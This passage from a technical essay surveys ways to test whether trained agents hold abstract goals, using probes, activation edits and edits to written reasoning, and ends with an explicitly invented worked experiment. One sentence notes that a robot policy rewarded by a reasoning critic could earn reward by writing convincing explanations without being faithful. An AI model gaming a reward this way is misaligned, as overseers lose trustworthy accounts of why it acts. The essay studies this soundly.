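| What the network encodes | Linear probe, all combinations | Non-linear probe, all combinations | Linear probe, trained on left turns and tested on right |
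|---|---|---|---|
| The turn only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The layout and the turn, separately | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| One unit for each combination of goal and turn | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The goal and the turn, separately | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row has a zero because "key on the left" always means that the agent wants the key when it turns left, but the ball when it turns right, so the probe gets every right turn wrong. In the third row, the network distinguishes every case, but its representations of "key, turning left" and "key, turning right" share nothing. A probe trained only on left turns therefore learns nothing about the units for right turns. An ordinary linear probe can't distinguish this network from the one in the bottom row, which is the only network with an abstract goal.

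Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) developed this measure in a study of monkeys, *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. The correct responses and the rewards depended on which of two contexts applied. Nothing on the screen indicated the context, which switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials. After a switch, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, so they must have inferred that the whole set of rules had changed.

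The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Just before an image appeared, cross-condition decoding of the context worked in all three areas. Just after, an ordinary linear decoder could still identify the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex about 90% of the time, but cross-condition decoding there was at chance. That area still carried information about the context, but no longer in an abstract format, as in the third row of the table.

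When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition performance for the context fell significantly in every area, by 0.07 to 0.11. Ordinary decoding did not fall significantly, and Bernardi and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that the format matters for behaviour. But ordinary decoding still fell by 0.05 to 0.07, which in two of the areas was almost as much as the fall in cross-condition performance, and its results were far noisier. The contrast may therefore be weaker than the significance tests suggest.

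They also tried the measure on an artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four. A linear decoder could read all 35 almost perfectly from the last hidden layer, though the network had been trained on only two of them. Cross-condition decoding exceeded chance only for those two.

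Those two distinctions were also the network's outputs. A policy outputs its action, so any policy network, cloned or not, is likely to represent the turn in an abstract format near its end. The goal is not an output, so finding it in that format is more informative. Cross-condition decoding still needs the raw-input control, because a visible instruction is the same whichever way the agent turns, and a decoder could read the goal from it.

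### Are states closer by goal or by action?

A simpler test compares distances between activation vectors and needs no probe. The investigator computes

S = mean distance (same action, different goals) − mean distance (same goal, different actions)

If S is positive, states with the same goal are closer together than states with the same action. In the corridor with one object in each arm, layout doesn't bias this comparison because both kinds of pair come from opposite layouts. If two agents turn left, one for the key and the other for the ball, the objects must have been in swapped positions. The same is true if two agents reach the key, one by turning left and the other by turning right.

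S shows which variable dominates, so a negative value doesn't mean that the goal is absent. Suppose a change of goal moves the vector by 2 units in one direction and a change of turn moves it by 3 units in another. S is then 2 − 3 = −1, although a cross-condition goal probe would score 100%. Bernardi and colleagues found an abstract representation of context in all three recorded areas using cross-condition decoding, but would have found it only in the hippocampus if they had just tested whether the trials clustered by context.

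The sign can also change from layer to layer. Early layers tend to reflect what the agent sees and late layers what it is about to do, so the goal is most likely to be found in the middle layers. In the grid worlds of Kobayashi and colleagues, probes decoded the subgoal less accurately near the output after long training. The investigator should therefore report S for every layer of both the agent and the clone, after rescaling the units so that a few with large activations don't determine the result.

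### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes on one agent, OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent had to move to a goal square in a grid. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid as text, with "A" for the agent, "G" for the goal and "#" for walls. The model reasoned briefly and then named a move.

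The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes. There were ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and ten runs on each grid. The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell as grid size and wall density increased.

The researchers then rotated, reflected or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes keep the difficulty the same but alter which moves reach the goal. A policy that had memorised a direction to favour would do worse, but none of the four changes significantly affected any measure. The tests used 300 pairs of grids, so they could have missed only fairly small effects.

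Three further layouts contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door and the key was useless, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In the last layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the agent took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. Its success rate there was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without the key.

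The useless key resembles the surplus keys that Langosco and colleagues' agents went out of their way to collect. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door. Some non-optimal moves would lead towards the key by accident, so it is unclear how unusual the 75% is. The size of the preference in the last layout is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't report how often the agent took the same path when no key lay on it.

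### The decoded maps

The researchers recorded activations at three fixed tokens that mark the end of the prompt, before the model starts to reason, and again at the same kind of tokens after it has reasoned. A probe received the activations and the coordinates of one square, and classified the square as a wall, open, the agent, the goal or outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produces a decoded map of the grid. The non-linear probe had 1,024 hidden units.

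A conference poster by Arghal and colleagues reports the pre-reasoning results separately for each grid size. Recall is the share of true goal squares that the probe labels as the goal, and precision is the share of squares it labels as the goal that are true goal squares.

| Grid | Non-linear probe | Linear probe | Recall for the goal | Precision for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 72.4% | 20.3% | 99% | 30% |
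| 9 × 9 | 69.4% | 28.7% | 93% | 18% |
| 11 × 11 | 74.7% | 31.6% | 83% | 15% |
| 13 × 13 | 70.7% | 27.6% | 94% | 9% |
| 15 × 15 | 69.0% | 39.1% | 87% | 7% |

(The paper itself gives 75.7% and 39.1% for the 11 × 11 grids.)

The probe's precision was low. In the largest grids, it labelled about a dozen squares as the goal for every real one. When the researchers picked only the most likely square, it was the right one in 80% of the smallest grids and 20% of the largest. Even in the largest grids, the average error was less than two steps, so the activations contain a rough location for the goal.

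Arghal and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the map non-linearly. This is doubtful because the linear probe adds a term for the activations to a term for the coordinates. Moving one square to the right therefore changes the probe's scores by the same amount in every grid, wherever the goal is. Such a probe couldn't read out a location even if the network encoded it linearly. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

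After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%. On the poster, recall fell from 83% to 56% for the goal and from 85% to 55% for the agent. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the grid broadly towards representing the next move. The map might also still exist elsewhere, because the probe reads only three tokens and the model can attend to the grid in its prompt.

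### Decoded beliefs and plans

Of the agent's moves that were not optimal in the real grid, 57.9% on average were optimal in the grid decoded from its activations. This could mean that the agent was pursuing the goal with a faulty picture of where things were.

However, the figure has no chance baseline. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square, so many mistakes would look correct by luck on a map with the goal in the wrong place. Scoring the agent's moves against decoded maps from other grids would show how many. A faithful record of the agent's beliefs should also predict its moves at least as well as the real grid does, but overall the moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map (86.9% against 82.5%, averaged over grid sizes). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their choice of a single most likely square for the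 goal and for the agent. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but extra candidates also give a move more ways to count as optimal.

Another probe predicted the next ten moves from activations at the same tokens. It predicted all ten at once so that it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. The best version, which had two layers, predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. For the first five moves together, the activations from before the reasoning gave better accuracy, at 7.3%.

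Random guessing would get all five moves right 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because an agent crossing a room tends to keep going in the same direction. Suppose it did so 70% of the time, a figure invented for illustration. A probe that predicted only the first move, with 41.5% accuracy, and repeated it would then get all five right in about 10% of cases (0.415 × 0.7⁴), so 7.3% need not reflect a plan beyond the next step. The researchers' evidence for a real plan is that a four-layer probe did no better overall than the two-layer one, though it should have if the probe were solving the maze itself. But the larger probe may have failed to do better because it overfitted its 3,000 training runs.

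Every prompt showed the goal as the letter "G", so a probe on the raw text could have located it perfectly. But the probed tokens are the same in every prompt, so the model must have carried the goal's location to them from other tokens. An untrained transformer also mixes information between tokens, and the paper reports no untrained network, raw-input probe or control task to show how much of the result comes from training.

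The study also doesn't include a behavioural clone. GPT-OSS-20B received no demonstrations of the grid task or comments on its attempts, so the study can't show which kind of training puts a goal into a network. Testing that would require running the same probes on a feedback-trained agent and its matched clone.

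## Changing the represented or stated goal to see whether behaviour follows

Arghal and colleagues also edited the activations they had probed. They paired 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the goal or the agent, choosing pairs with no optimal move in common. They then ran the model on one grid and replaced some of its activations with those from the other. If the model used the edited activations to choose its move, the move should have changed to suit the other grid. They tried layers 7, 15 and 23 one at a time, both at the tokens they had probed and at the grid's tokens. The move didn't change in any of 456 runs.

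Replacing the activations in every layer at once did change the move, but this proves little. At the grid's own tokens, the replacement is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid. At the token just before the move, it overwrites the final layer's activations, which determine the model's answer, so it copies over the other run's move.

### Why readable information may go unused

A probe can read a variable that the rest of the network does not use. Suppose two units both encode the goal, with +1 for the red key and −1 for the blue ball, but the layers that choose the action read only one of them. Since the units always agree, a probe can rely entirely on the other. Editing that unit then reverses the probe's output and has no effect on the agent. The network may also keep the information for another purpose, such as predicting comments.

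A successful edit is more informative than a failed one, because a failed edit doesn't prove that the information is unused. The network may hold other copies of it, or later layers may recompute it from the prompt. Arghal and colleagues favour this kind of explanation for their result, and suggest that the information is spread across layers.

### Editing the goal in the corridor

Take the corridor with the red key in one arm and the blue ball in the other, and let an instruction name the object to fetch. The most direct edit is an activation swap, often called activation patching:

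1. The agent runs twice in the same layout, once with the key as its goal and once with the ball.
2. The investigator saves the activations from the key run at a chosen layer and step.
3. In the ball run, the investigator puts the saved activations in place of the originals and lets the network finish its computation.
4. The agent continues to the end of the episode, and the investigator records its route and which object it picks up.

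The saved activations may contain the coming turn as well as the goal. If the key is on the left, "turn left" and "fetch the key" would both send the agent to the key. Adding a direction avoids this problem. Let v be the average activation with the key as the goal minus the average with the ball as the goal, taken over layouts in which each goal requires left and right turns equally often. The turn then cancels out of the average. The edit is

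e′ = e + αv

where e is the activation vector and α sets the strength. The weights of a linear goal probe can replace v. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* uses a version that adds only as much as it needs to,

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

where h is the activation vector, p is the probe's weight vector and α is now the value the probe should report. If the probe already reports at least α, nothing changes.

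To score the edit, let K be the share of episodes in which the agent fetches the key. The redirection score is

R = (K_edit − K_ball) / (K_key − K_ball)

K_ball and K_key are measured in unedited runs with the ball and key instructions, and K_edit is measured in runs with the ball instruction and the edit. If the agent fetches the key in 4% of unedited ball runs, 94% of key runs and 76% of edited runs, R is (76 − 4)/(94 − 4), or 0.8. A score of 1 would mean that the edit makes the agent fetch the key as often as changing the instruction does.

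### What counts as a changed goal

A change in the next action alone is weak evidence. Every policy network has activations near its output that decide the move, and pushing them towards "left" turns the agent left even if it has no goal. Evidence for a goal needs more:

- The whole route changes, in layouts that played no part in finding v. The same vector has to send the agent left when the key is on the left and right when it is on the right, and no stored turn can do both.
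- The agent moves as well as before. It still goes round crates, avoids walls and picks up objects at its usual rate. An edit that merely disrupts the network can also change the route.
- Random directions of the same length leave R close to zero. The investigator should try many and report the spread, because a few of them may have large effects.
- The same procedure on the clone gives a lower R. The clone needs its own v, because its activations may be arranged differently, and the edit should be just as large relative to its normal activations.

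It also matters whether the investigator uses the same edit vector at every step or needs a new edit at each junction. The agent still has to work out the route in the first case, but the investigator is choosing it in the second.

### The maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to change a trained agent's goal in this way. They used one of the maze agents from Langosco and colleagues, which had been trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner. A layer about halfway through the agent's network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Looking at these by eye, they found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was.

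They swapped the activations of these channels between mazes and looked at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The most likely move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the swapped activations came from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

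This test concerns a single move. In another test, they set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this with the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to each square. Averaged over all squares in 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 for the edit to one channel and 0.695 for an edit to all 11. At 0.647 per move, the agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating only 1.3% of the time, though it can stray and still arrive. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. It was hard to make the agent visit squares far from the route to the upper right corner.

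Mini and colleagues also tried adding vectors to the network's activations and subtracting them. They computed a cheese vector by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the upper right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. A vector that simply controlled how much the agent wanted something would work in both directions, so these vectors are cruder than that. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. In those cases, the edit changed where the agent's target seemed to be rather than what kind of thing it pursued.

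### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. They trained linear probes to predict two things for each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The predictions formed routes, so they could serve as a picture of the agent's plan.

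The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. Each figure below covers 200 levels and five probes. The random vectors had about the same length as the probe vectors.

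| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Finishing the puzzle by the long route is much better evidence than a changed move. The researchers stopped adding the direction once the agent had entered the long route or pushed the box onto it, and the agent still had to finish the puzzle. But they kept marking the short route as "never" at every step, and they chose the squares by hand for each level.

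The random vectors also had a substantial effect. For the agent's route in layer 3, their success rates averaged 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Since there were only five values and none was below zero, at least one set of random vectors must have redirected the agent in more than two thirds of the levels. This may be because the levels have only two routes, so anything that steers the agent away from the short one leaves the long one. A third route would help to distinguish a new plan from a disturbed one, as would a third arm in the corridor.

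*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* tested a similar network on hard levels, where adding the probe's vector was not enough. It compared how well several probes predicted the future with how often editing the activations they read changed the agent's behaviour to match the edit.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
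|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| The next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| The next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best case counts an edit as successful if it works for any alternative direction, excluding pushes that would obviously ruin the level. The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but editing the next-box representation hardly ever had the intended effect. Of the variables in the table, the next target is the closest to a goal, and editing it had the smallest effect.

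When the researchers stopped editing the agent's activations to favour a bad plan, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. The edit may have changed the plan but not the goal of getting boxes onto targets. A simpler explanation, which the paper suggests, is that the researchers had edited the activations for only one square, while those for the other squares still supported the old plan.

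Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found that this network's plan can be read without a probe. Individual channels stand for a direction, and a high value at a square means that the box or agent there will move that way. Wiping the memory of the 59 channels that hold the plan lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Some of that difference came from wiping more channels, but wiping a random 37 of the plan channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

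They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, using 10,000 moments of play. Editing the channels for box movement worked 86.3% of the time, and editing those for agent movement worked 53.2% of the time. The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from editing channels that hold only the agent's next move. Changing the agent's next action is therefore not enough to show that a channel holds its plan beyond that step.

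Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network builds its plan by extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When they strengthened the weights that extend these routes by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 ones. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other training runs. This is strong evidence that the agent uses an internal plan, but it doesn't show whether the agent could pursue a different goal, because the goal in Sokoban never changes.

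### An agent that resisted retargeting

Craftax is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. It offers many goals, and some depend on others. For example, the agent must make a pickaxe before it can mine iron. In a preliminary study, a researcher trained a transformer with about five million parameters on a billion steps of the game and tried to change the model's goal.

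The researcher trained linear probes to predict which achievement the agent would complete next, which item it would gather or craft next, and which square it would interact with next. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation were accurate too, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next task obvious. That was already a reason to doubt that the network encoded a separate goal. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

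Editing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, rewarding each for only one thing, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, and penalising large changes to the weights. Transplanting the most-changed weights, a small part of the network numbering between roughly 500 and 50,000, into the original agent made it do about as well at the new task as the retrained copy. When the original agent received the weights for two tasks at once, it mostly pursued both.

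The transplanted weights might set how much the agent values cows or coal, or they might strengthen a reflex, such as hitting any cow that comes into view. The researcher considered a reflex more likely than long-range planning towards a goal. The transplant also brings in the results of new training, so it can't show that the original agent had a goal. It is weaker evidence of reasoning with abstract goals than editing the agent's activations while keeping its weights fixed.

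### What imitation built in Othello-GPT

None of these studies compares its agent with a clone. An experiment with the board game Othello shows why that comparison is needed. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million recorded games. Its input was only lists of moves, such as "E3", without the board or the rule that placing a disc can flip others. It learned to predict the next move, so its loss is the same as in behavioural cloning. After training, its top choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

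A non-linear probe could predict the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To test whether the model used this board information, the researchers changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the opposite colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting every wrong or missing move as an error.

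| Board after the edit | Errors per position without the edit | Errors per position with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible to reach in a real game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The model's predictions fitted the edited board even when no sequence of moves could have produced that board, so the model can't have been recalling a similar game. Editing five successive layers worked best, because unedited layers tend to restore the old board. This may also be why the edits to single layers in GPT-OSS-20B failed.

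The board is abstract in the way the abstraction claim requires, since many different sequences of moves lead to the same position. The model learned to represent it through imitation alone, and that representation affected the model's choices. Finding such a variable in a feedback-trained agent therefore doesn't show that the feedback made a difference, unless the matched clone lacks the variable or doesn't use it.

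But a board position is a fact about the situation, not a goal. The moves in these 20 million games were random legal moves, so there was no strategy to imitate. The equivalent in the corridor is a clone that represents which arm holds the key. If its turns depend on that variable, that is enough for the claim, but it doesn't show that the clone would pursue the key in other ways.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler edit. Earlier linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" had reached only about 75% accuracy, but probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%, because the model encodes the board linearly relative to the player about to move. Adding these probes' vectors to the activations reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the more complicated method. If a goal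 probe fails in the corridor, the investigator may similarly have chosen the wrong labels, such as "left arm" and "right arm" when the network encodes "ahead of me" and "behind me".

The same study found that, late in the game, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer of the model than the complete board did, so the model must have had another way to find them. Edits to the board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors on average. A successful edit therefore shows that a variable can control behaviour, but not that it is the only thing that normally does.

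### Does the agent act on the goal it states?

Many agents now write out their reasoning before they act. An agent trained on comments can learn to talk about goals without acting on them. For example, it may write "I need the red key" and then turn left at every junction, wherever the key is. Some designs, such as Thought Cloning, feed the written thought into the choice of action, but only a test can show whether the action depends on the thought's meaning.

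Text is easier to edit than activations. For the corridor, the main edits are these:

| Edit | Example | Expected if the agent acts on its stated goal |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | The agent has to move at once | It finds the right object less often |
| Cut it short | The agent has to move after one sentence | The move is unsettled until the goal appears |
| Replace the goal | "I need the blue ball" | It fetches the ball |
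| Contradict the instruction | The instruction names the key, the reasoning names the ball | It fetches the ball |
| Rephrase the goal | "What I'm after is the red key" | Nothing changes |

The edited sentence should name the goal but not the move. If it ends with "so I turn right", a right turn shows only that the agent follows the stated move.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) studied language model agents that handle files, using pairs of histories that differed in whether a log file was locked. Across 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B, using its own reasoning, moved the file in 4 of the locked versions and 37 of the unlocked ones. When the researchers gave each version the reasoning written for the other, it moved the file in 39 of the locked versions and 4 of the unlocked ones. When they changed only the statements about the lock, whether the model moved the file changed in just one pair. The action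 followed the conclusion and plan in the text, even when these no longer fitted the stated facts. To test whether a stated goal matters, it may therefore be better to edit the goal and let the agent rewrite the rest of its reasoning.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared edits to text with edits to activations in a grid world. Editing the agent's written reasoning strongly redirected which action it preferred. Editing an internal representation that predicted the agent's decisiveness had much less effect. That representation isn't a goal, so the result doesn't show that text generally matters more than activations. The agent's preference also settled well before the reasoning ended, so the later sentences came too late to be the reason for the choice. Changes in the accuracy of its stated beliefs accounted for only a small part of its changes of mind.

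Robot policies give similarly mixed results. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a policy that receives camera images and an instruction, writes its reasoning and then moves a simulated robot arm. The researchers swapped the objects named in the instruction but gave the policy the reasoning it had written for the correct instruction. The correct reasoning restored 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to the wrong instruction. A policy can ignore the text when the scene already makes the task clear, and in a wider set of 40 tasks, corrupting the reasoning did the most harm where only language specified the goal.

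*Fast ECoT* (2025) cut a robot policy's reasoning short by forcing it to act after the first i steps, then measured the distance between that action and the one it took after full reasoning. A large distance suggests that the remaining steps affected the action. With no reasoning, the distance was notably small, so the policy could already produce nearly the same action. The paper attributes this to the policy's base model, which acted without reasoning. A large distance would also be ambiguous, because an action forced partway through the reasoning may simply reflect an input the policy never met in training.

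The usual way of training such policies doesn't guarantee that the action depends on the written plan. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes robot policies that learn from demonstrations annotated with written plans, using a weighted sum of a text loss and an action loss. A policy can lower both losses by working out the plan and the action separately from the same image. The paper studies a related gap, between what the written plan calls for and what the robot's movements bring about. Clumsiness can also cause this gap, so a robot that writes "pick up the red key" and drops it may have acted on its stated goal.

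Reasoning can also be functional, in that it improves performance, without being faithful to how the policy decides, a distinction Gammelli and Pavone (2026) make in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. In their human evaluation of a leading driving model, better reasoning was not consistently linked to better driving paths. They then trained a critic to score whether the reasoning matched what the model saw and whether its steps fitted together, and used the scores as a reward. On artificial tests of rare situations, the resulting policy responded to changes 1.6 times as well as a leading alternative, which suggests that the training made it more sensitive to the situation. But the critic can't see how the policy decides, so a policy could also earn its reward by writing more convincing explanations.

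These tests need a matched clone, just as edits to activations do. A clone trained on written plans may follow an edited goal as readily as the feedback-trained agent, and we would then learn nothing from the edit about the effect of the comments. If an investigator changes "I need the red key" to "I need the blue ball" and the agent still fetches the key, whichever arm it is in, the sentence does not influence the route, but the agent may still have a goal in its activations.

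## A complete test worked through with numbers

The experiment described here combines the comparisons and tests from the previous sections. Nobody has run it, and all its results are invented for illustration.

The test takes place in a grid world like BabyAI, which the policy sees as images. The agent must fetch one of two keys, red or blue. In half of the missions a sentence names the target key, and in the other half the agent passes a locked door in the target key's colour. A corridor with crates in it then leads to a junction. In every training layout, the target key is in the left arm and the other key is in the right arm, so "turn left" and "go to the target key" fit the training data equally well.

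### Five groups with the same budget

All policies start from one pretrained model that handles images and text, and all clone the same 12,000 demonstrations. The demonstrations have to be the same because their source affects how much a clone learns. In *BabyAI* (2018), imitation needed 1.5 to 2 times fewer demonstrations on two levels when they came from agents trained by reinforcement learning. Training then continues differently in five groups:

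- The clone keeps training on the demonstrations.
- The clone with filtered rollouts makes 24,000 attempts of its own and also trains on the successful ones.
- The scalar group receives a number after each first attempt.
- The scrambled group receives a comment written about a different episode.
- The language group receives the comment on its own attempt.

The last three groups train with the same method, similar to the one in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*. The policy makes a first attempt, then a second with feedback on the first in its input. One update trains it to make the improved choices without feedback, and another trains it to use feedback, on second attempts only. Each group gets 12,000 pairs of attempts, which gives it as many rollouts as the filtered clone.

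The number and the comment should express the same judgement. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), a study of machine translation, shows one way to do this. A separate model rewrites an evaluator's comment in different forms while keeping the score, the main issue and the recommendation fixed. In this test, a program records what went wrong, then outputs either a number or a sentence such as "you picked up the blue key, but the mission was to fetch the red one". The sentences never name a move, so the agent can't copy moves from them.

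### Decisions made before training

The amount of training can decide which method wins. McCallum and colleagues also trained an agent by standard reinforcement learning on up to about 36,000 attempts, and it generalised no better than a random policy. In the original BabyAI experiments, similar tasks took between 1.4 and 2.7 million episodes, even with simpler observations. The investigator therefore tests each policy after 25%, 50% and 100% of training to see whether any group is still catching up, but bases the verdict only on the final results. Each group gets the same number of tuning runs on separate layouts, and the investigator then trains it with ten seeds.

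There are four tests, all on new layouts:

1. Ordinary layouts: 1,000 layouts with the target key on the left. This is enough to detect a five-point gap between two policies if they get different results on no more than 30% of layouts.
2. Conflict layouts: 300 layouts with the target key in a new arm straight ahead and the other key on the left. Each episode starts just before the junction, and the score is how often the policy enters the target key's arm first. Choosing an arm at random would give 33%.
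3. Goal decoding: a linear probe learns to read the target's colour in missions that state it in words, and the investigator tests it on missions that show a coloured door. The keys are equally often in each arm, and guessing gives 50%.
4. Goal editing: the investigator changes the activations from one target to the other and measures the redirection score, which is 1 if the edit works as well as changing the mission.

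The agent receives no feedback, except in the ordinary test, which also includes a second attempt after a comment. An agent can learn from the environment's reactions, so these should be the same whether it succeeds or fails. In the no-feedback condition of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent gets the same acknowledgement after correct and incorrect submissions. Similarly, picking up either key in the grid world ends the episode with the same message.

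The investigator also writes down the criteria for success. To support the performance claim, the agent must beat the filtered clone by at least five points on ordinary layouts, with a 95% interval above zero. The pass marks for the other tests are 70% on conflict layouts, 75% for decoding and a redirection score of 0.5. The investigator will attribute the agent's goal to the feedback only if the agent also beats the filtered clone by 20 points on conflict layouts.

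### What each explanation predicts

A good result has four possible explanations, and more than one may be true at once. For example, an agent could learn to avoid crates and also acquire a goal.

| Test | Better selection of actions | Help received at test time | Knowledge already in the pretrained model | Goal acquired through feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layouts, no feedback | Agent leads the clones | No lead | Small lead or none | Agent leads the clones |
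| Ordinary layouts, second attempt after a comment | Similar lead | A lead appears | Small lead or none | Similar lead |
| Conflict layouts | All turn left | All turn left | Agent and clones go to the target | Agent goes to the target, clones turn left |
| Starting model, before any feedback | At chance | At chance | Above chance, or rises with random rewards | At chance |
| Goal decoding | Near 50% | Near 50% | High in the starting model and the clones | High only after feedback |
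| Goal editing | No redirection | No redirection | Redirects the clones too | Redirects only the agent |
| Scrambled feedback | Less gain than correct feedback | No lead | Goes to the target anyway | Turns left |

### Checking the starting model

The simplest check is to run the four tests on the pretrained model before it has seen a demonstration or a comment. But a low score doesn't prove that the model knows little about the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared saved stages of OLMo, an open language model. Two of them had 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic. After identical training with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

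They propose training with random rewards as a further check. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any lasting improvement must come from what the model and the prompt already contain. The prompt can contribute a lot. When random tokens replaced the question but the instruction to solve a maths problem remained, one stage of OLMo rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

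The effect varies between models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that Qwen had already seen the test problems, but Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated problems.

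In the grid world, the investigator trains ten copies of the starting model on the same missions, with random rewards and no demonstrations, and reports their average because a single run can mislead. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. Finding no gain from random rewards is also weak evidence, because some stages of OLMo improved with correct rewards and hardly at all with random ones.

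### First set of results: a better agent that turns left

These invented figures are averages over ten seeds.

| Policy | Ordinary layouts | Conflict layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4% | 33% |
| Starting model after random rewards | 5% | 31% |
| Clone | 70% | 5% |
| Clone with filtered rollouts | 77% | 6% |
| Scrambled feedback | 76% | 6% |
| Scalar feedback | 84% | 7% |
| Language feedback | 86% | 8% |

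The language group beats the filtered clone by nine points, with an interval from 6 to 12, so it meets the standard for the performance claim. The language group made these attempts without feedback, so the lead can't come from live hints. Its lead over the scalar group is only two points, with an interval from −1 to 5.

On conflict layouts, the agent turns left 89% of the time. Lack of skill doesn't explain this, because the agent picks up the target in 97% of episodes when placed beside it in the new arm. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a goal-directedness score above 1 would mean the investigator had misjudged this ability. The probe predicts the target's colour with 52% accuracy, and the redirection score is 0.04.

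The investigator can claim that training with language feedback produced a better policy than cloning with the same number of rollouts, on new layouts of the kind used in training. Numerical feedback given at the same moments worked about as well, so the results don't support attributing the improvement to the words. They also don't support the claim that the agent fetches the key it was told to fetch. The agent has become better at getting past crates and picking up whatever is on the left.

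### Second set of results: the clone has the goal too

Suppose the same experiment, with a different pretrained model, gives these invented results instead.

| Policy | Ordinary layouts | Conflict layouts | Goal decoding | Redirection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
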